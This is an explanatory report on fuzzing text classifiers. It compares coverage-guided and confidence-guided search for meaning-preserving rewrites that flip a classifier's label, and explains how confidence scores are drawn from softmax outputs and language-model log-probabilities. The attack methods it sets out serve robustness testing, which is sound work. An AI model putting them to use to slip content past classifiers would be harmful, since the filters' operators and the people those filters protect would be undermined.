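# Fuzzing text classifiers with confidence scores as feedback

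## What does it mean to fuzz a text classifier?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs a program on them, and records the ones that make the program fail. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Fuzzing a text classifier means automatically rewriting a text many times to find a version that keeps the meaning but gets a different label. The idea draws on two lines of research. Software engineers have fuzzed ordinary programs since the late 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have spent about as long looking for inputs that mislead classifiers. The two fields use similar methods but sometimes describe them in different terms.

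### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned during training. For each text, the network computes one number per label and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence score.

In an invented example, a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into "positive" and "negative". For "The soup came late, but the staff could not have been kinder", it returns "positive" with a confidence score of 0.83. Someone rewrites the review as "The soup was slow to arrive, though the staff were as kind as could be". The classifier now returns "negative" with a score of 0.54, although a human reader would take the two reviews to mean the same thing.

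The rewritten review is an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term for a sample that resembles an original but changes the model's prediction. For text, *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) requires that *f*(*X′*) ≠ *f*(*X*) while *X′* preserves the meaning of *X*, where *f* is the classifier, *X* is the original text and *X′* is the rewrite. The model being tested is called the target classifier.

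NIST traces the earliest work on such inputs to 1988, and the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. Much of the later research dealt with images, where the task is easier in one respect because pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Words can't be changed so gradually, and any change may alter the meaning. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for testing language software, gives the example of a military dispatch that reports heavy combat and asks for reinforcements. After a few small edits, including a misspelling of "location", the classifier files the dispatch under "Replenishment Method" instead of "Battlefield Situation". But one of the edits turns "heavy combat" into "heavy fierce", which is not English, and the paper uses the example partly to criticise the older methods that produce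 such edits.

### From random characters to guided search

Fuzzing originated when a researcher logged on to a workstation from home over a bad telephone line on a stormy night. The rain put stray characters into the commands, and these characters unexpectedly crashed programs that should have returned an error message. Fuzzing first appeared as a class assignment on a project list from autumn 1988, which is on Barton Miller's page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

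In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; journal version 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So turned the accident into an experiment. They wrote a program named fuzz that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard tools, such as editors and compilers, on different versions of UNIX. On the six systems that they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the tools crashed or hung. Only a crash or an endless loop counted as a failure, so a program that ended normally with a wrong answer passed. This made the method easy to apply, because nobody had to work out the correct output. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and found that every system they could compare had become more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

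Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. If a program continues only when four bytes match a fixed value, random bytes will pass that check about once in 4.3 billion tries. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) says more generally that a fuzzer with no knowledge of a program's internal structure has trouble reaching much of its code.

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, dealt with this by measuring code coverage, meaning which parts of a program an input reaches. It inserts a few instructions at each branch point to record the jumps each run makes between blocks of code. AFL queues any input that causes a new jump so it can change that input further, and it discards most others. If the program in the example checks its four bytes one after another, and each correct byte opens a new branch, then a fuzzer that saves partial matches needs about a thousand tries at the right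 byte instead of billions.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document first written for AFL, compares the approaches on GNU patch, a tool that applies lists of edits to files. The starting file, a dummy text, reached 163 distinct jumps. Over a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing reached 265 and AFL's method reached 2,597. The blind fuzzer's best input contained the first four bytes of a valid edit list, whereas AFL produced a list with four sections. AFL's own developer ran the test, and on only one program, so the tenfold gap may not be typical.

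Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe AFL and its successor AFL++ as the most widely used fuzzers. Their loop also fits the general model that Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, drew from a survey of the field:

1. **Seeds.** The fuzzer starts from a pool of seeds, which are usually well-formed inputs that a person has supplied.
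2. **Scheduling.** A rule picks the seed to work on next. AFL++ favours small seeds and ones that it has picked less often.
3. **Mutation.** A mutator changes the seed to make new inputs. AFL++ has 32 kinds of change, from flipping one bit to deleting a whole block, and in its main stage it stacks between 2 and 16 of them. One seed can yield anything from 16 to many thousands of inputs.
4. **Execution.** The fuzzer runs the program on each new input. A bug oracle, which is a check for forbidden behaviour, decides whether the run counts as a failure.
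5. **Feedback.** Inputs that did something new join the pool, and the loop starts again until time runs out.

American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* also describes a trimming step, in which the tool shortens an input as far as it can without changing how the program behaves. Keeping a pool of inputs matters because one that looks unpromising now may be the only way to reach some other part of the program. Some earlier fuzzers kept only one input and tried to improve it steadily. According to AFL++'s documentation, that greedy approach appeared to do little better than blind fuzzing in the developer's tests.

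Researchers have also applied fuzzing to language model prompts. The fuzzing loop can stay the same for a text classifier, but the bug oracle has to change.

### A failure without a crash

Early fuzzers could rely on crashes and hangs to reveal bugs, but a text classifier rarely crashes on a strange sentence. It returns a label, and a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Fuzzing a classifier therefore requires some way to identify wrong labels, even though nobody has labeled the thousands of sentences the fuzzer generates.

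Software testers had faced this difficulty long before, with programs whose answers are too laborious to check. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking whether the answers to related inputs are consistent with each other. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route of length 34 from A to B is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from B to A must have the same length. The tester therefore runs the program from B to A as well, and if the answer is not 34, the program has a bug. Matching answers don't prove that 34 is correct, since both may be wrong.

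A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, specifying how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For a text classifier, the basic relation is that texts with the same meaning should get the same label. If the two soup reviews mean the same thing, "positive" and "negative" cannot both be right, so the tester knows there is an error without knowing which label is wrong. Researchers usually start with texts that the target classifier labels correctly, so that a flip means the new label is wrong. A method's success rate is the share of those texts for which it finds a flip.

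*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tests several relations on a small neural classifier, using about 200 short reviews. Replacing words with synonyms never changed the label. The label stayed the same in 98.5% of cases after typing errors and 96.5% after changes in word order. Adding a negation should reverse the label, but did so in only 28.5% of cases. Some of those failures may be the fault of the test, because a template that inserts "not" will not reverse the meaning of every review. The synonyms came from a fixed list, without any search for ones that would change the label, so a more persistent tester might have found some.

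The basic relation, that a rewrite with the same meaning should get the same label, has exceptions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that tells Modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but should change the label. The relation holds only where the label depends on meaning, as with sentiment or topic. Even then, someone has to confirm that the rewrite kept the meaning, which is difficult.

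This demand also affects the mutation step. Flipping random bits in a review would produce gibberish, and the tester learns very little when the classifier changes its label on gibberish. The mutator has to paraphrase instead, either by replacing individual words with synonyms from a list, as in the method of Xiao and colleagues, or by having a language model rewrite the whole text. Kitsios and colleagues describe fuzzers that repeat their loop for millions of inputs, whereas Liang and colleagues allowed only 100 queries, or calls to the target classifier, when they compared attacks on text classifiers. With so few queries, how much the tester learns from each one matters a great deal.

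Strictly speaking, "fuzzing" doesn't quite fit text classifiers. Manès and colleagues define it as running a program on inputs from outside the range it is meant to handle, but a sentiment classifier is meant to handle inputs like a polite paraphrase of a restaurant review. The loop still carries over from software testing, including its pool of seeds and its use of partial progress.

### What the tester can see

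The tester's access to the target classifier determines how much partial progress the tester can see. With full access, the tester has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the network's input would shift its output. With score access, the tester sends in a text and gets back probabilities along with the label. With label-only access, the tester gets back only the label.

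Suppose a first rewrite of the soup review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.83 to 0.55. The label is still "positive", so someone who sees only labels has no reason to prefer the new version. With scores, they can see that the rewrite is most of the way to changing the label and build on it, much as AFL builds on an input that got one byte right. Real shifts can be far smaller; in Karanam and Bhargav's experiment, the synonym swaps that changed no label moved the confidence score by an average of 0.0011.

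Full access is generally called white-box, but the names for the other two levels vary. Software testers call fuzzing gray-box when some signal from each run guides the search, as coverage does in AFL. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (He, Tang and Chen, 2026) follows this usage and treats confidence as gray-box feedback. Its tool, ContentFuzz, rewrites posts until a classifier assigns them a different stance. Many papers on language processing call the same access black-box because the tester sees only what the model returns. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and receive either labels or probabilities.

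The split between the two fields has exceptions, however. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025), a paper on attacks on language models, calls score access gray-box. Xiao and colleagues come from software testing and use the confidence score to guide their search, yet they describe their method as black-box. Their label fits the stricter definition given by Manès and colleagues, in which a black-box fuzzer observes only a program's inputs and outputs, because a score that the classifier returns is an output.

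| Source | Scores visible | Only the label visible |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | black-box, "score-based" | black-box, "decision-based" |
| Liang and colleagues | black-box, "soft-label" | black-box, "hard-label" |
| Formento and colleagues | gray-box, "soft-label" | black-box, "hard-label" |

In this report, gray-box means that the attacker can see some signal beyond the final answer, such as a confidence score, but not the weights or gradients. NIST uses the term for partial knowledge of how the model was built, such as its architecture without its weights. A search that uses confidence scores is a score-based attack, and one that uses only the final answer is a label-only attack. Two "black-box" results may rest on quite different information, so readers comparing success rates across papers need to check what the attacker could see.

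## Why guide the search by confidence and not by coverage?

AFL works because code coverage identifies inputs that reach new parts of a program. Code coverage is of little use on a text classifier because a neural network runs almost the same code whatever text it receives. Researchers have therefore measured coverage of the network's internal values instead. These measures can show how varied a set of tests is, but on language models they help only a little in finding errors. A confidence score measures how close one text is to getting a different label, so it is more useful to a tester who wants to flip that text's label.

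### Every text runs the same code

An ordinary program branches on its input in many places, so different inputs run different code. A neural network has few such branches. It multiplies the numbers that represent the text by large tables of weights, applies a simple function to each result, and repeats this layer by layer. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the underlying software may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the tables, which is the same for every input. Two reviews with opposite sentiments can therefore run the same lines of code and differ only in the numbers that pass through them. A fuzzer like AFL would save the first review and then find almost no new coverage in any other.

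In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks that handled images, driving, PDF files and Android apps. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every network, and a single input was enough for most of them, so a tester who relied on code coverage would have stopped there.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines many numbers into one output, and it counts as activated when that output exceeds a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

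NCov(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Here *T* is the set of test inputs, *N* is the set of neurons, out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is the threshold.

Suppose a sentiment classifier has five neurons and the threshold is 0.5. The table gives invented values for the soup review and two rewrites of it, tested in that order.

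| Text | Outputs of the five neurons | Coverage so far | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 2/5 = 40% | 0.83 |
| Rewrite A | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 3/5 = 60% | 0.88 |
| Rewrite B | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 3/5 = 60% | 0.55 |

A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage keeps rewrite A because A activates the second neuron for the first time. It discards rewrite B, which activates no new neurons, even though B brings the classifier much closer to changing its prediction. A fuzzer guided by confidence keeps B and discards A.

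Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. But Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random digit images can bring coverage close to 100%, which leaves little new coverage to guide a fuzzer's search.

Later researchers therefore defined stricter versions:

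- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into *k* intervals, and counts the intervals that the tests reach.
- **Boundary coverage** counts how often the tests push neurons above or below their training range.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only values above the range.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for some input.

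### Fuzzers guided by coverage

TensorFuzz was an early attempt to put such a signal into a fuzzing loop. It records an activation vector for each input, which is a list of the outputs of many neurons. Treating every new vector as new coverage would be useless, since almost any change to the input changes the vector slightly and the fuzzer would keep everything. TensorFuzz instead looks up the most similar vector it has already stored. It adds the input to the pool only if the distance between the two vectors exceeds a chosen limit *L*:

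min over stored vectors *a* of ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*‖ > *L*

Odena and Goodfellow deliberately used a badly written loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training, to train a digit classifier. The classifier reached 98% accuracy and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. Searching for new behaviour makes sense for a fault like this, which is rare and could be anywhere. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, adds or replaces a random character, regardless of how this changes the meaning.

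Odena and Goodfellow often got good results with TensorFuzz by tracking only the logits, the raw numbers from which a classifier computes its confidence score. TensorFuzz checked whether these numbers were new, whereas a confidence-guided fuzzer checks whether they have moved towards another label.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma et al., 2018) compared six kinds of coverage as feedback on seven image classifiers, in 24-hour runs. The fuzzer mutated images in batches, changing properties such as brightness or rotation by amounts that should leave the object recognisable, and kept a batch if it raised coverage. Across the seven classifiers, it found about 19,500 images that caused errors when guided by plain neuron coverage, and about 54,200 with the most productive criterion. These totals compare the criteria only with each other, not with unguided fuzzing.

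On one of the seven networks, fuzzing guided by plain neuron coverage found no errors. After 24 batches, no new image raised coverage, so the pool stopped growing. Every later image was therefore only one change away from an image already in the pool, and one conservative change rarely caused an error. When coverage stops rising too early, the fuzzer can no longer build on its own changes.

*CoCoFuzzing* (2021) applied the idea to models that process program code. In each round, it tries every type of edit on a program and keeps the version that activates the most new neurons. It repeats this for up to three edits per program.

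### What coverage adds on language models

Until recently, there was little evidence on whether coverage criteria work for language. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The models included BERT, a common basis for text classifiers, and a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights.

They first tested whether coverage responds to errors or to any change in the text. They took 5,000 correctly classified texts and measured how much coverage rose when they added adversarial versions. They then measured the rise from adding versions with similar small edits that did not change the label. In one of their examples, misspelling "How" as "Htow" does not change the label, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does. If coverage were a good sign of errors, the adversarial texts should have raised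 it much more than the other edited texts did.

In the study by Ren and colleagues, adversarial texts raised coverage by only about 0.32 percentage points more than harmless texts on average, according to its summary; another passage gives 0.28. In models like BERT, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 points with adversarial texts and 19.3 with harmless ones. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, the harmless texts raised it slightly more. The widest gap for any criterion and model type was 2.2 points. Repeated sampling suggests that many of the differences are real, but nearly all of the rise came from the texts being new. One possible reason for the small gaps is that the study averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which may hide the effect of a single edited word.

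Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets they built by making small edits to far fewer texts. Coverage ranked these sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks. In a similar test of whether a set included more than one class of text, coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

Finally, they used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Each version of the fuzzer started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones. When a new text raised coverage, the fuzzer kept it for further editing. The mutator made word-level edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing a tense or repeating a word. They ruled out swapping words because it can change the meaning, as when "man" and "telescope" trade places in "I saw a man with a telescope".

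| Feedback | Adversarial texts in 10,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | about 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | about 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | about 157 seconds |
| All three combined | 2,045 | about 265 seconds |

Plain neuron coverage made almost no difference. The combination found 4.56 percentage points more adversarial texts than random mutation, a relative gain of 29%. That improvement is worthwhile if computing time is plentiful, but the extra time needed is hard to judge without a time for the random version. The combined run took about 7,700 seconds on tasks where the model writes text instead of choosing a label.

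The gain may also overstate what coverage contributed. The random version appears to have edited only the original texts, while the guided versions could also edit their own earlier results. Some of the extra flips may come from making several edits to the same text. This could also help explain why the combination did best, since it kept a text if any of the three criteria rose and so had more edited texts to work from. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of edited texts, chosen at random. The study reports a single count for each version and doesn't name the classifier used in this run, so how much the numbers would vary is unclear.

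The results may also not carry over to fuzzers that use a language model to rewrite whole sentences. Such rewrites change many words at once, so more of them would probably count as new, and coverage would distinguish useful rewrites from useless ones less well. Ren and colleagues did not test a version guided by confidence.

### Coverage without access to the network

All of these measures require the outputs of individual neurons, which a tester can't see when the classifier runs on someone else's server. The tester can instead measure coverage of the inputs. *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks* (Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad, 2024) does this for classifiers that assign an emotion to a tweet.

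They describe each sentence by the emotions of its verbs, adjectives, adverbs and nouns. A sentence might combine a sad verb with a joyful adverb, for example. With four parts of speech and up to six emotion labels for each, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations, too many to test conveniently. The method therefore looks at only *k* parts of speech at a time:

COV = (number of combinations that the tests contain) / (C(*n*, *k*) × *α*ᵏ)

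Here *n* is the number of parts of speech, *α* is the number of emotion labels, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* parts. There are 6 × 36 = 216 combinations to cover for pairs and 4 × 216 = 864 for groups of three.

The existing tweets covered 62% of the pairs and 32% of the groups of three. Karbasizadeh and colleagues asked a language model to write sentences for missing combinations, which raised coverage by an average of 14% for pairs and 18% for groups of three. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the original tests to 88% with the new sentences for pairs and 85% with those for groups of three.

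Lower accuracy may not mean that the new tests found real mistakes. Six other classifiers, not people, labelled the new sentences by weighted vote, and they may have been wrong on these unusual texts. Karbasizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences for groups of three differ considerably from real-life language. Their method is useful for finding kinds of text that a test set has missed, but it generates new sentences and doesn't show how to rewrite an existing one until its label flips.

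### Novelty and progress

Coverage and confidence lead to different searches because they reward different things. Let *S* be the texts tested so far, *x* a seed, and *x′* a rewrite of it that still has the original label. The two rules for keeping the rewrite are:

- **Coverage:** keep *x′* if Cov(*S* ∪ {*x′*}) > Cov(*S*).
- **Confidence:** keep *x′* if Conf(*x′*) < Conf(*x*).

Coverage feedback rewards texts that take the network into new states. Whether a text counts as new depends on everything the fuzzer has already tried, so the search keeps spreading out. That suits a tester who wants to find many different faults and doesn't know where they are. Confidence feedback instead directs the search towards one fault by comparing each rewrite only with the text it came from. A rewrite counts as progress if the classifier is less certain of the original label, whether or not the network enters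 a new state.

Software testers also use progress as a signal, in a method called directed fuzzing. A directed fuzzer starts with a target, such as a line of code that a programmer has just changed, and favours inputs whose runs come closer to that line, measured in steps through the program's structure. Böhme and colleagues described such a fuzzer in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017). In a text classifier, the target is a flip, and confidence takes the place of distance. The comparison is approximate, because a drop in confidence from 0.83 to 0.55 doesn't guarantee that any acceptable rewrite will lower it enough to cause a flip.

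ContentFuzz uses confidence because it needs only one rewrite of a given post that changes the predicted stance, so the search doesn't have to be complete. It also argues that internal measures are impractical because they require access to the network and don't scale to large language models. The objection about access holds for any classifier that a tester can reach only through a server, but the one about scale now looks too strong, since Ren and colleagues measured coverage on a model with 7 billion weights. For their fuzzer, however, they chose the three criteria that needed the least computation.

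An experiment by Pei and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off. Their tool searches for images that similar networks classify differently, using gradients to lower one network's confidence in the original label while maintaining the others'. It can also search for inputs that activate neurons no earlier input has activated. In three trials on digit images, adding this coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14% (from 871 to 776 in the first trial) and increased the total pixel change from the original images by 7–30%.

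Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade, because many of the extra disagreements found without coverage may have the same underlying cause. However, they measure diversity by distance from the original image, which isn't quite the same as variety among the faults. With text, greater distance could even be a drawback, because the rewrite has to keep the same meaning.

A confidence-guided fuzzer is still "coverage-style" in that it keeps AFL's loop and replaces only the feedback. The pool of seeds still matters, because the search can get stuck on a text that no rewrite improves, and the fuzzer then needs other texts to return to.

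By using confidence instead of coverage, the tester loses any measure of how much of the classifier's behaviour has been tested. If the fuzzer finds a flip, the tester has one fault, but if it runs out of queries, the tester knows only that this search failed on this text. Running the fuzzer on many varied texts helps, but the variety comes from the tester's choice of texts and not from the feedback.

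High neuron coverage gives little assurance that a classifier will withstand small edits to its input. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 5,000 ordinary texts activated every neuron in BERT at the lowest threshold. BERT classified them all correctly, but small edits could still flip its labels.

### Evidence from ranking tests

No study appears to have run the same fuzzer on the same text classifier twice, once with coverage as feedback and once with confidence. The closest evidence comes from test prioritisation, where a tester has many unlabelled inputs and wants to check the likely mistakes first. *TopoMap* (2025) describes three main ways to rank the inputs: by coverage, by the classifier's uncertainty, and by "surprise", meaning how far the network's internal values are from those it produced in training.

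*DeepGini* (2019) introduced a widely used uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the labels:

DeepGini(*x*) = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*)²

The score is about 0.28 for the original soup review, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, and about 0.50 for the rewrite, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The highest possible score for two labels is 0.50. With two labels, DeepGini therefore ranks texts in the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest confidence. With more labels, the rankings can differ because DeepGini uses all the probabilities.

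*DeepGini* reported that its score separated tests better than neuron coverage did, and that the tests the score ranked first were more useful for improving the network. The score also takes little computation. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), a replication study, notes that the amount depends only on the number of labels.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares a coverage-based ranking with one that uses only the confidence score, and its datasets include two text datasets, AG News and DBPedia. On these two, coverage scored between 25 and 52 and confidence between 73 and 91 (higher is better). The gap remained on adversarial tests, where coverage scored 42.7 and confidence 75.8 on AG News.

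Results on images were more mixed. Confidence did better on ordinary images, but coverage did better on adversarial images in three of the four datasets. The paper suggests that attacks on images may happen to trigger rare internal states, which coverage can detect. Coverage may therefore catch some errors that a classifier makes with high confidence.

Recent research on ranking tests doesn't always include coverage. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) re-tests uncertainty and surprise on language models for code. It uses these signals only to decide which tests to check first, not whether an answer is correct. The same limit applies in fuzzing, where a low confidence score doesn't show that the classifier got a rewrite wrong.

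The results on AG News and DBPedia favour confidence by a wide margin, but ranking is easier than fuzzing. A ranking method only has to pick out likely mistakes among existing texts, while a fuzzer has to choose texts that will lead to a mistake after further rewriting. A text with low confidence may be a poor starting point if every rewrite that would flip the predicted label also changes the text's meaning.

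## How is a confidence score obtained, and when is it a useful signal?

How a tester gets a confidence score depends on how the target classifier produces its label. A classifier built for a fixed set of labels computes the score itself. A language model that writes its label as text assigns a probability to each piece of text, and the tester has to combine these probabilities into a score. Either way, the score helps the search only if it falls as rewrites get closer to changing the label.

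### Classifiers with a fixed set of labels

A stance classifier sorts posts by whether they favour a proposal, oppose it or take no side. Two of the classifiers that He and colleagues fuzzed were built on BERT and the similar RoBERTa, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A final layer turns that list into one logit per label, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

P(*k* | *x*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

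Here *x* is the text, *z*ₖ is the logit for label *k*, and the sum runs over all the labels. The confidence score is the largest of the probabilities:

Conf(*x*) = max over *k* of P(*k* | *x*)

Suppose a post supports closing a town's main street to cars, and the classifier computes logits of 2.0 for "favor", 1.0 for "neutral" and 0.0 for "against". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "favor" with a confidence score of 0.67.

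The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the available labels, so a text that fits none of them, such as a recipe, can still get a high score if one logit is much larger than the others.

### Language models that write their label

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Many services report the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability:

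*l*ᵢ = log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the whole prompt, including the post and the instructions, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the answer. The probability of writing the whole label is the product of the probabilities of its *m* tokens. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so He and colleagues add up the log-probabilities and take the exponential:

Conf(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × … × *p*(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁) = exp(*l*₁ + … + *l*ₘ)

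If a label consists of two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.02, the score is exp(−0.12), or about 0.89. Multiplying the two probabilities, 0.905 and 0.980, gives the same result.

Each extra token can only lower the product, so a label with many tokens may score lower than one with few for reasons unrelated to the post. This matters little when the fuzzer compares rewrites with the same label. Formento and colleagues cite the more basic objection that a token's probability mainly reflects the model's certainty about the next word and may not capture its uncertainty about the meaning of the whole text.

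### Restricting the output to valid labels

A language model can write the same label in several ways, such as "Favor" and "favor", which splits the label's probability among the spellings. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found "ocho" and "-eight" among the possible tokens when the model's usual answer was 8. The user also reported that the model nearly always wrote 8 even though the list gave 7 a much higher probability. This is one person's report, but it is a reason to check that a service's log-probabilities match the labels its model writes.

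He and colleagues avoided stray answers by using guided decoding, which blocks every token that can't lead to a valid label. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are then scaled up to add up to 1. If each label is a single token, the new probability is:

P′(*k* | *x*) = P(*k* | *x*) / Σ P(*j* | *x*), summed over the valid labels *j*

Suppose a model assigns a post probabilities of 0.85 for "Favor", 0.10 for "Against" and 0.05 for "Neutral". After the post is reworded, the model assigns 0.51 to "Favor" and 0.34 to "favor", with the other two unchanged. The two spellings still total 0.85, so confidence in the stance is the same, but a fuzzer that tracks only "Favor" would count the drop to 0.51 as progress. Restricting the output to the three capitalised labels makes the new score 0.51 / 0.66, or about 0.77, which removes most of the false drop. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings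 would remove all of it.

Under the restriction, once the first token of a label rules out all the other labels, the remaining tokens have a probability of 1, so only the first token affects the score. The restriction can also hide the fact that the model gives every label a low probability. If the three labels had probabilities of only 0.018, 0.001 and 0.001, the restricted score would still be 0.90. A service may compute the log-probabilities it reports before or after applying the restriction, and the tester needs to know which.

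### What the score shows about a flip

The confidence score is the probability of the label the classifier predicts. Once a rewrite changes that label, the score is the probability of the new label, so it no longer measures progress away from the original one.

With three labels, the score must lie between one third and 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the largest can't be smaller than their average. The prediction can't change while the original label's probability is above one half, because the other two labels then share less than one half. Even below one half, the prediction may not change. For example, a label with 0.40 is still predicted if the others have 0.35 and 0.25. With two labels, the prediction changes at exactly one half.

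These limits apply to each text separately. One rewrite can lower the original label's score from 0.90 to 0.20, so a fuzzer may find a flip without encountering a score near one half. The lower limit of one third also requires the label probabilities to sum to one. A language model with unrestricted output can write a label whose probability is well below one third.

### Confidence or margin

With three or more labels, the confidence score leaves out how the remaining probability is divided. The margin takes this into account by subtracting the second-highest probability from the highest. The two measures can disagree about which rewrite is closer to a flip, as in this invented example:

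| Rewrite | Favor | Neutral | Against | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

A fuzzer guided by confidence prioritizes A, and one guided by margin prioritizes B. B will flip if slightly more than 0.03 of the probability moves from "favor" to "neutral", whereas A needs a shift of more than 0.105. The margin is therefore the better measure of how close each text is to a flip. But A may be the better seed for a tester who wants the label "against", because the classifier gives that label almost no probability for B.

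With two labels, confidence and margin rank every text in the same order, because the margin is 2 × Conf(*x*) − 1. He et al. guide their search by confidence alone, although all their datasets have three labels.

The margin also requires more information. A classifier with a fixed set of labels usually returns all their probabilities, but a language model may return only the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option to also see up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. That is enough to compute a margin if the labels begin with different tokens and other spellings don't take their places among the five.

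### Why the score need not be calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Of all the texts that a calibrated classifier labels with a score of 0.80, it gets 80% right. One common measure of the mismatch, which Formento and colleagues use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

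ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *n*_b is the number in group *b*, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average score. If a classifier gives 100 texts a score of 0.90 and gets 70 of them right, the error is 0.20.

A fuzzer uses the score to check whether one rewrite scores lower than another, not to estimate how often the classifier is right, so any change to the scores that preserves their order has no effect on the search. Squaring them, for example, would turn 0.83 and 0.55 into 0.69 and 0.30, and the fuzzer would still choose the second text. Formento and colleagues found that confidence could guide a search even when the models were imperfectly calibrated, though they got their scores by prompting the models to state their confidence in words.

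However, overconfidence can change the order. Suppose a second classifier's logits are exactly twice the first's. It predicts the same label for every text, but with more confidence. Its confidence scores for rewrites A and B are 0.63 and 0.56, so a fuzzer guided by confidence would now choose B instead of A. The difference between the two largest logits doubles for every text, so ranking by that difference gives the same order for both classifiers. With only two labels, doubling the logits never changes the order of the confidence scores either.

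Calibration matters if the tester compares scores between classifiers or uses a fixed cutoff, such as giving up on any text whose score stays above 0.95. It also matters if someone takes a low score as evidence that the label is wrong.

### Saturation, rounding and noise

Ranking becomes difficult when scores are close to 1. With two labels, narrowing the difference between the logits from 2 to 0 lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.50. Narrowing it from 10 to 8 is the same amount of progress in logits, but lowers the score only from 0.99995 to 0.99966. A score in this range is saturated, meaning large changes inside the classifier barely affect it.

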